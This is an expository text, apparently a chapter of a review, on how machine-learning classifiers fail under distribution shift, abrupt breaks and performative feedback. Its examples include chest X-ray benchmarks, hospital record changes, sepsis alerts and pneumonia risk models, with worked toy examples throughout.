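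### Subsets that reverse the trend

Teney and colleagues varied the models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, varied the test cases instead. Their method, OODSelect, searches a benchmark's test set for cases on which better networks do worse:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same data and measure each one's accuracy in distribution.
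2. Record which networks classify each test case from the new environment correctly.
3. Give every test case a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between accuracy in distribution and accuracy on the selected cases as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the selection at a chosen size.
4. Measure the correlation on the selected cases again, using networks that had no part in the selection.

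The correlation was positive across each full test set, but every benchmark contained a subset where it was clearly negative. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Benchmark | Networks | Test cases | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
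| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The chest X-ray networks learned from four collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the test images came from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on all the test images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. On the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 on all the test images and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about 16% of the total. That subset included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the images left out looked like the training images, such as bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. On PACS, the correlation was negative only for a small subset, and it was about zero for a subset containing 60% of the test images.

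A search for cases that reverse a trend will find some even if they arise only by chance. Suppose that 1,000 networks guess at random on each of 2,000 images, so their guesses are unrelated to their accuracy in distribution. On about half of the images, correct guesses will happen to have a slightly negative correlation with that accuracy. If those 1,000 images are selected, the networks' accuracy on them will have a correlation of about −0.62 with their accuracy in distribution.

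This objection can be tested on new networks, whose correlation on the same 1,000 images would be about zero if they guessed too. Salaudeen and colleagues tested their subsets on networks that the search had not used, and the negative correlations persisted. When they also used different architecture families for the search and the test, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A smaller test set alone does not explain the reversal either, because random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set.

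Testing on held-out networks cannot rule out causes that affect all networks alike, the most important of which is wrong labels. If a test image of a healthy patient is labelled "abnormal", better networks will be marked wrong on it more often. To check for general difficulty, Salaudeen and colleagues examined the cases that networks misclassified most and found a correlation near zero rather than a negative one, so the selected cases are not simply the hardest ones. This does not fully rule out wrong labels, because the most misclassified cases could include both mislabelled images and ones that are merely hard.

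The researchers also ran the test with vision-language models, which had learned from general images and text and had not been trained on these tasks. Their accuracy on the selected cases rose with their accuracy on the original data, with correlations of 0.62 or more on the five image benchmarks reported. If wrong labels had caused the reversal, they should have lowered the better models' scores here too, unless all of these models were close to guessing. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what networks learn from the particular training data. The researchers warn that this result does not prove vision-language models are robust, since some of the models may have seen the test images before.

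Average accuracy on a subset covering three-quarters of a test set can fall as networks improve in distribution, even if accuracy falls on only a fifth of the test cases. Suppose that for each point networks gain in distribution, their accuracy rises by one point on 80% of the test cases and falls by three points on the other 20%. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.2 points. But if a subset contains all of the 20% that get worse and only enough of the improving cases to make up 55% of the test set, average accuracy on that subset falls slightly. The 77% for chest X-rays therefore does not mean that better networks do worse on 77% of patients. A correlation of −0.60 also does not measure how many points of accuracy they lose.

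The search also does not identify the feature responsible. In the X-ray data, a subset differed significantly from the full test set in patients' sex and race, in the frequency of certain conditions around the lungs, and in the presence of medical devices. The devices bring to mind the chest tubes discussed earlier, but a difference in frequency does not show that the networks relied on them. Attempts to describe the selected photographs with language models gave inconsistent results. The evidence supports the claim in the conference proceedings abstract that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of pooling unlike cases, but it does not show how much of the reversal comes from spurious correlations.

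### How common concept shift is

Results on image benchmarks may be poor predictors of results on tabular data. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the probability of a label given the pixels hardly changes between environments. Tables often lack variables that influence the label, so the probability of a label given the recorded variables can change when those missing variables do.

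Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured the effects of such shifts with 22 learning methods and more than 86,000 model configurations on five tabular data sets. To separate concept shift from covariate shift, they compared a classifier's errors in the old and new environments on the kinds of case common in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier trained in California misclassifies 20% of people of these kinds in California and 29% in Puerto Rico. The comparison holds the mix of people fixed, so concept shift accounts for the nine-point difference.

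| Task and change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
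| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last change is artificial, made by resampling Californians of different ages. It lowers accuracy more than several of the natural changes do, but models keep roughly the same ranking, as they do in the image benchmarks. Where concept shift dominates, the correlation between models' accuracy before and after the change is weak, and for traffic accidents it is almost absent.

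In these tables, accuracy fell by more than eight points in 169 pairs of environments, and concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of those pairs. Because this figure covers only large losses, it doesn't measure how often classifiers lose that much accuracy when used in a new place. Liu and colleagues also examined five comparisons that researchers commonly use, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women, and found that the classifiers did nearly as well as ones trained on the target group. Popular tabular tests can thus be as mild as popular image tests.

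Newer measurements tentatively support the same conclusion for tabular data. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that the usual correction for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the lost accuracy. The paper concludes that covariate or label shift alone cannot explain the losses, but it also suggests that the correction may have failed for lack of data. In one case, correcting the classifier's use of six features recovered all the lost accuracy. This would fit the hypothesis that few mechanisms change at once, but the paper notes that a small correction to a classifier does not prove that the underlying change was small.

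*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined why a language model became less accurate at recognising toxic comments in part of the CivilComments dataset. It found evidence of covariate shift (a change in the inputs) but no evidence of concept shift (a change in how inputs relate to labels). The comments in the affected subgroup were more often about politics, race and identity.

All such measurements are limited to the kinds of cases that appear in both the training data and the new data. If a classifier learned only from patients under 60 and the new patients are all over 60, the training data don't show how common the disease was among patients over 60, so nobody can say whether that has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two environments do not cover the same feature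 values, and proposes a measure that remains well defined.

Concept shift also includes changes that don't support the causal school's argument. Dropping non-causal features may help if a symptom's mechanism has changed, but not if the shift comes from an unrecorded cause, such as the sunshine in the ice cream example. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables like this explain the shifts they found. Their results therefore show that severe changes occur in ordinary tables, but not that causal features would have stayed reliable under them.

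### What a fair test would contain

A fair test of the causal claim must change the mechanism of a non-causal feature without changing the label's mechanism. The change must be large enough that the feature does more harm than good. Most benchmarks vary something else. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the new environment contains new kinds of input, such as sketches instead of photographs, from correlation shift, where familiar features go with different labels. Most research by then had concentrated on data sets dominated by diversity shift. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that measurements made for NICO++, a collection of 200,000 images, found only a narrow range of shifts in earlier data sets.

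Versions of the same benchmark can differ in how severe the change is. ERM failed on the original Colored MNIST test, but in a version that Zhou and colleagues used, it reached 90% after training on 2,000 images, three points below a network given only grey images. With 500 training images, the gap was 13 points. Researchers would therefore have to measure how strongly each feature is linked to the label before and after the change, and report this alongside the accuracies.

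Whether a change is new to a classifier depends on the training data as much as the test data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that adding a training environment to Colored MNIST where colour agrees with the label less often, but still usually, leaves accuracy far lower in the environment where that relationship is reversed than in the others. Adding a training environment where the relationship is already reversed brings the accuracies close together. A test of whether causal knowledge helps with an unprecedented change must therefore keep examples of that change out of training, while a test of ordinary practice should include whatever examples a developer would have.

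The comparison should include the best classifier that uses every feature, the best one restricted to causes, and one restricted to features that were stable in training, whether causal or not. Without the third, better results from the causal classifier might only show that stable features help. Researchers should label the features and choose the environments before they see any results, and choose settings without looking at the new environment. They should also include changes in the label's own mechanism, where the theory predicts that causal features may do worse. Several test environments are better than one, and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) offers a way to compare them. The study measures whether models that do well on one new test set also do well on another, after controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

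Even a test with all these properties would show only whether causal features protect a classifier once a correlation has collapsed. It would not settle the other disputed question, which is how often correlations collapse, and the empirical group mainly claims that such collapses are rare. On the misspecification argument, tests of robustness should exclude every benchmark that shows accuracy on the line, but the remaining benchmarks would contain only severe changes and could not be used to estimate how often those occur. For that, researchers would need a sample of the changes that classifiers in use have met, including the many after which nothing went wrong.

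## What happens when the data change abruptly

Benchmarks compare a classifier's accuracy before and after a change. A classifier in use also has to make predictions immediately after the change, when its training data no longer apply and few new labels have arrived. Its accuracy during this period depends on which mechanism has changed, and its developers can repair it sooner if they know which one.

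### Three breaks in the barometer model

In the barometer model, a drop in pressure makes both a low reading and a storm likely, and a storm follows a low reading with probability 0.72. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data from this model and then freezes it, so that it gives a storm probability of 0.72 after every low reading. Then one of the model's three mechanisms changes overnight: the needle jams at "low", pressure drops occur on 60% of days instead of 30%, or storms follow only 30% of drops instead of 80%.

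| Change | Frozen classifier's probability of a storm after a low reading | True probability | Error of the rule "forecast a storm when the reading is low" | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.72 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| The needle jams at low | 0.72 | 0.31 | 69% | 31% |
| Drops become twice as common | 0.72 | 0.78 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Storms follow only 30% of drops | 0.72 | 0.28 | 30.2% | 16% |

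When drops become twice as common, the frozen rule makes a few more errors but remains the best available. The other two changes make it much worse than never forecasting a storm.

A forecaster with the causal model can correct for the jammed needle on the same day, provided that someone reports the fault. Cutting the arrow from pressure to barometer gives 0.31 without any new data. A report that drops have become twice as common is just as useful. The forecaster replaces 0.3 with 0.6 and leaves the other two mechanisms alone:

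- P(B low) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59
- P(S and B low) = 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.458
- P(S | B low) = 0.458 / 0.59 ≈ 0.78

The report does not need to include the new frequency. If nothing else has changed, the share of low readings equals 0.05 + 0.9 × P(D), so a long run of days with 59% low readings implies drops on 60% of those days.

The model helps much less when storms stop following drops as they used to. From a report of this change, the forecaster learns that P(S | D) is outdated, but not its new value. If that value could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of a storm after a low reading could be anything from 0.01 to 0.90. The readings alone cannot narrow this range, because 32% of them are still low. The forecaster has to wait for low readings and count the storms that follow, and getting ten low readings takes about a month.

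If nobody reports anything, the causal model is as outdated as the frozen classifier and gives 0.72 in all three cases.

### Representing, detecting, locating and recovering

A model represents a break if it has a separate part that can change while the rest stays the same. The causal model of the barometer represents all three breaks. The frozen classifier has a single number for low readings, so it cannot distinguish a faulty instrument from a change in the weather.

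Detecting a break means noticing that new data no longer fit the old model. This is easy for the jammed needle because, if days are independent, ten low readings in a row have a probability of about one in 90,000 under the old model. Less obvious breaks can also be detected without labels. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to compare the recent and earlier outputs of a classifier that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Their method detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but none after two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage.

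Simpler signals can also warn of trouble. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in clinical use and found that missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning than outcome labels, which took time to arrive. But a method that looks only at a classifier's inputs and outputs cannot detect that storms have stopped following pressure drops, because the pressure readings and the frozen classifier's forecasts keep their old distributions.

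Locating a break means finding out which mechanism changed. Suppose that the share of low readings rises from 32% to 59%. Pressure drops may have become twice as common, or the barometer may have developed a fault that makes it read low on 44% of days without a drop. The probability of a storm after a low reading is 0.78 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so a developer who detects the change but attributes it to the wrong mechanism will move the forecast in the wrong direction. The readings fit both explanations equally well, but a second barometer or a count of storms could distinguish them. Storms would occur on 52% of days in the first case and 31% in the second.

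In real data, the source of a change is harder to identify because many inputs change together. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score for US veterans, notes that a change in how patients use health care may also affect their access to laboratories, and therefore the distribution of their test results. Someone who looks at one input at a time would mistake this single change for several.

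Recovery means the predictions become accurate again. It does not always require the earlier steps, because retraining on enough new labels restores accuracy even if the developer never learns what changed. Locating the break is most useful while new labels are scarce.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He argued that governments could not rely on models fitted to past data to forecast the effects of a new policy. People decide how much to spend, invest and work partly according to the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour and, with it, the relationships the model was fitted to.

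The best-known application concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation lowers unemployment only when it takes people by surprise:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While the central bank keeps inflation at 2% on average, people expect 2%. In years when inflation happens to reach 6%, unemployment is 3%, so a model fitted to the record will predict 3% unemployment for any year with 6% inflation. If the government then holds inflation at 6% permanently, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to its usual 5%. The model was accurate only while the old policy lasted.

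Lucas wanted economists to base their models on people's preferences and on technology, which he thought a new policy would not change. In the example, this means modeling expectations as a separate mechanism. The model can then represent the new policy as a change to one mechanism and calculate its effects.

The idea that only some relationships survive a change goes back at least to 1944. In a work from that year that Nastl and Hardt cite, Haavelmo compared economic regularities to the relationship between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat road. A driver can measure this relationship precisely, but it stops holding as soon as someone alters the engine.

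The critique also applies to causal models. A model that leaves out expectations may have every arrow pointing the right way and still treat people's responses as fixed. When the policy changes, those responses change too, contrary to the principle of independent causal mechanisms. The same can happen when people respond to a classifier's output. Adding expectations solves the problem only if the modeller knows how people form them.

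### A hospital changes its record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that stored its intensive-care records. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and the other measurements also received new codes. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) examined how this change affected classifiers that use data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die there.

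They retrained each classifier every year on all earlier data and tested it on the following year. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from 2003, the first test year, to any later year. One version of the classifiers received the 181 original codes, and the other received 68 groups, in which experts had combined codes for the same quantity and converted their values to common units.

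| Classifier | Largest fall in AUROC, original codes | Largest fall in AUROC, expert groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a network that models missing values | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The hospital's new software changed how measurements were recorded. A racing heart was as dangerous as before, but it no longer appeared in the inputs that the classifiers had learned to use. This break resembles the jammed needle in the barometer example.

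Annual retraining did not help at first, because the records from before the switch contained no examples of the new codes. Most of the classifiers were slow to recover. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data.

The experts' groups worked because they reflected how the hospital produced its data, in which both codes stood for the same heart rate. Nobody had to draw a complete causal graph or restrict the classifier to causes of death. An automatic method that grouped codes by their written descriptions helped some classifiers but not the random forest or the LSTM.

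The usual way of testing, which shuffles the years together, would have hidden much of the problem. On the original codes, Nestor and colleagues' random forest scored 0.82 when tested this way but averaged 0.76 when tested year by year. With the expert groups, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

### Sepsis alerts at the onset of COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

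Part of the increase came from a change in who was in hospital. Hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, leaving a sicker group behind. If none of the missing patients would have triggered alerts, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day and the share would have risen to 14%. But alerts rose to 1,363 a day, so the hospitals must also have had more patients whose data resembled sepsis.

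The distribution of the program's inputs therefore changed, much as the distribution of readings does when pressure drops become more common. The hospitals detected this change within weeks, but the number of alerts does not show whether the link between those inputs and sepsis changed too, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. COVID-19 can make patients severely ill without the bacterial infection that many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume. The hospitals needed more staff or different procedures if the extra alerts were mostly right, and needed to repair the program if they were mostly wrong.

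### New imaging software and an old threshold

In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) documented an abrupt change in a known mechanism, the software for an ultrasound technique that estimates the stiffness of a breast lump from the speed of waves passing through it. They trained classifiers on 1,288 patients examined with the original software, then tested them on 385 others examined with both the original and an updated version. Both sets of test measurements came from the same patients, so only the measuring mechanism could differ. The first speed measurement averaged 2.95 metres per second with the original software and 4.80 with the update.

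| Classifier | AUROC, original software | AUROC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two of the three classifiers did better after the update, although nobody had retrained them. The update was meant to separate benign from malignant lumps more clearly, and these two classifiers benefited from that. MARS, which had been slightly better than XGBoost before the update, became the worst of the three. Even when developers know exactly which mechanism has changed, they have to test how each classifier responds.

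AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients. If a software update raises every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more healthy patients cross a fixed threshold. Google's program for reading mammograms had a similar problem in a trial at 12 screening sites in London, which Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They set the program's threshold using data from 2016 and ran it in 2023 without letting it influence care. It ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, but it would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

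After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They relied mainly on the recall rates, so they did not have to wait for cancer diagnoses.

The cause is only partly known. In the older data, the program had recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer scanner and 6.3% of those whose images came from its predecessor, so the scanner probably contributed. The human readers' results had also shifted between 2016 and 2023, which suggests that the women attending had changed too. These changes may have built up over seven years, but they all affected the program from its first day of use because its threshold dated from 2016.

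### Whether causal models adapt faster

Once new data arrive, a developer can update the whole model without knowing which mechanism has changed. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* that a model with the correct causal direction will adapt from fewer examples. They compared two models of variables A and B, where A causes B and each variable has N possible values. One model stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A | B). Before any change, both fit the data equally well.

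Suppose that P(A) changes. The causal model has to re-estimate only the N − 1 numbers that describe P(A). Its values for P(B | A) are still correct, so further training does not change them on average. The other model has to re-estimate N² − 1 numbers, because P(B) and P(A | B) both change. With ten values per variable, that is 9 numbers compared with 99.

Bengio and colleagues simulated 10,000 such changes with ten values per variable. The causal model adapted faster, and its advantage was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data, the two models became equally good. They proposed discovering causal direction by checking which model adapts faster. They expected the advantage to be smaller if P(B | A) changed instead.

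*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) found that counting parameters is not enough to predict how quickly a model adapts. The standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move rather than how many there are, so the paper compared the squared distance between each model's old and new parameters. When the cause changes, this distance is at least K times as large for the reversed model, where K is the number of values each variable can take. When the effect changes, either model can have the smaller distance.

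Pressure and the barometer reading illustrate both results. The causal model stores the probability of a pressure drop, P(D), and the probability of a low reading with and without a drop. The reversed model stores the probability of a low reading, P(B low), and the probability of a drop given each reading. The table shows the sum of the squared changes in the log odds of these probabilities.

| Change | Causal model | Reversed model |
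|---|---|---|
| Drops become twice as common | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| The barometer reads low on 50% of days, whatever the pressure | 17.3 | 17.9 |
| The barometer reads low on 95% of days, whatever the pressure | 34.7 | 31.0 |

In the last row, only one number in the causal model has to change, the probability of a low reading without a drop, while three have to change in the reversed model. But that one number has to rise from 5% to 95%, and the changes to the reversed model are smaller overall.

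In experiments with random distributions over variables with 20 values, Le Priol and colleagues confirmed that distance matters. When they drew all probabilities uniformly, the causal model adapted faster to changes in the cause and the reversed model adapted faster to changes in the effect, but the causal model did better on average across the two. When they put most of the probability on a few values, the causal model had a slight advantage after changes in the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes in the effect.

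Later studies are more favourable to causal models but report only modest advantages. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapt slightly faster than other modular models, overfit less, and concentrate their updates in the modules whose mechanisms have changed. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) extends the distance calculation to data with a sensitive attribute. The causal model is at least as close in the cases the paper analyses, though one result needs an additional condition.

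These comparisons all assume that the developer updates every part of the model at once. A developer who knows which part has broken can re-estimate only that part. The causal model's main advantage is therefore that it lets the developer use this knowledge. The evidence that it also learns faster without this knowledge is weaker.

### Retraining and networks trained on simulated shifts

In practice, developers mostly retrain ordinary classifiers and have to decide how much old data to keep. Old cases may follow a mechanism that no longer exists, but recent ones may be too few to learn from. In the Toronto hospitals, Subasri and colleagues got the best results by updating the classifier with 60 days of recent data whenever they detected a shift. They report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic over leaving the classifier unchanged. This figure needs confirmation because AUROC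 cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged classifier would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trained a prior-data fitted network to predict labels rather than the effects of interventions. The training data were about 31 million simulated data sets whose causal models change over time. For each data set, the simulator draws a random causal model and selects a few of its links to change. A second random causal model takes the date as input and sets the strength of each selected link at that date. Because the same model controls all the selected links, their changes can be correlated.

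The simulator thus builds in the assumption that changes affect a few mechanisms and follow some pattern over time.

Helli and colleagues tested the network on 8 artificial and 10 real data sets. They gave it cases from earlier periods and had it predict labels in later ones. Their results for CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, also show the effect of discarding old data.

| Method | AUROC in later periods, artificial data | AUROC in later periods, real data |
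|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, all periods, without dates | 0.613 | 0.794 |
| CatBoost, latest period only | 0.684 | 0.752 |
| CatBoost, all periods, with dates | 0.730 | 0.796 |
| Strongest competing method | 0.749 | 0.820 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.844 | 0.822 |

On the artificial data, where the shifts were stronger on average, training on the latest period alone worked better than pooling all periods without dates. On the real data it worked worse, because the harm from having fewer training cases outweighed the benefit of using only recent ones.

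Drift-Resilient TabPFN had a large advantage on the artificial data, but its lead of 0.002 on the real data was smaller than the margin of error. Its other results on real data were somewhat better, with an accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 71.2% for the strongest competitor, and probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on real data partly to weaker shifts and partly to more complicated ones, which are harder to extrapolate. The network did almost as well without its special encoding of dates, so the improvement came mainly from the simulated shifts.

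The simulated causal models used to train the network shift gradually, which limits how well it can handle an abrupt break. Suppose the probability of a storm after a pressure drop fell from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 over four years. A network trained on many such trends could reasonably predict 0.4 for the fifth. If the probability instead stayed at 0.8 for four years and then suddenly fell to 0.3, the earlier data would give the network no basis for predicting the fall. Neither this simulator nor Thumm and Chen's later one includes one-time breaks, and training on them could at best help the network recover sooner.

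## When acting on a classifier's output changes what it predicts

A jammed barometer or a new record system changes the data independently of the classifier, but using a classifier can also change the data. If people act on its predictions and their actions affect the outcome, deploying it replaces the mechanism by which they previously made those decisions. Developers can anticipate this change, but all their training data predate it.

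### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

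Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records cover 1,000 patients with asthma, of whom 5% died, and 9,000 without, of whom 11% died. A classifier trained on these records predicts risks of 5% and 11%, and tests on further records from the same hospitals will confirm them. The hospitals then send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, which includes all the patients with asthma. If 25% of these patients die without intensive care, 250 die instead of 50.

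The classifier correctly estimated P(death | asthma), which was 0.05 under the old policy, but the decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(home)), which is 0.25. The second number cannot be estimated from the records because no patient with asthma stayed at home.

Restricting the classifier to causal features would not have prevented the mistake. Asthma affects whether a pneumonia patient dies, and under the old policy its overall effect was protective because it led to better care. Adding the treatment as a feature would help only if some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. Even then, doctors might have chosen the mildest cases to go without it.

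The project's most accurate programs were neural networks. On one data set, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided to use logistic regression on patients. They knew how to repair the asthma problem in a network, but not what similar patterns it might have learned, for instance about pregnant women, who may also receive more aggressive treatment. In a logistic regression, they could read the weight on each feature and change it.

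Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer method with readable weights to records of 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. They suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these associations too.

An expert can set such a weight to zero or make it positive, but cannot tell from the records how large it should be. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The advantage they get from doing so might remain even if hospitals sent them home, so knowing why the pattern exists is not enough to correct it precisely.

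### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence their own target. In its notation, D(θ) is the distribution of the data when a model with parameters θ is in use. In Pearl's terms, this is the distribution under do(θ). The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so it doesn't cover abrupt changes caused by something other than the model.

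A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than the loss any other model would have on the data that model would produce.

Their biased coin example can describe a bank with two equally large groups of customers. 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default if everyone had a risk score of 50%. The bank charges customers with higher scores more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Each percentage point of score above 50% adds 0.2 percentage points to the default rate, and each point below subtracts 0.2. The table shows the first group, and the second is its mirror image.

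| Model | Score | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the bank retrains on the latest records each time, its scores for the first group go from 70% to 74%, 74.8% and 74.96%, approaching the stable 75%. The optimal model has a lower error, although its scores are further from the true probabilities. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, and the resulting interest rates make each group's behaviour easier to predict. It is optimal only in prediction error, since it also causes the most defaults in the first group.

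Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, the multiplier is 0.2, so the distance shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. If any part of the condition fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

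Thresholds violate the condition because a tiny change in a prediction can trigger a different action. For example, suppose a traffic forecast gives the probability of a jam on a certain road. If it is at least 50%, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam, but if it is lower, they all take the road and cause one. No forecast is stable, so a developer who retrains on the latest day alone will forecast 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and will be wrong every time.

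Such jumps also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention that public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo get around the problem by having the developer choose at random among several models produced by a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They prove that the resulting mixture is approximately stable, no matter how people respond. For the traffic forecast, retraining on all the days so far is enough. The forecasts become 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to find such mixtures while trying fewer models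 on real people.

Stability prevents endless retraining, but it does not make the predictions useful or the outcomes good. In the traffic example, the road is still jammed on about half the days, and a forecast of 50% does not help drivers choose a route.

### Harm that looks like accuracy

The pneumonia classifier's mistake would have shown up in its error rate, because patients it marked as low-risk would have died. Other classifiers can do harm while their measured performance improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a classifier to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, who are those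 with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps.

Invented numbers show the effect on AUROC, with tied pairs of patients counting half. Half of the patients have each type of tumour.

| | Before: all patients treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
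| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The classifier looks better after deployment because its use has widened the difference between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would count this as a success.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. The classifier uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, and the old policy determines which. A rise in AUROC means that the groups' outcomes have moved apart, and a fall usually means that they have moved closer together.

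| New policy | Old policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
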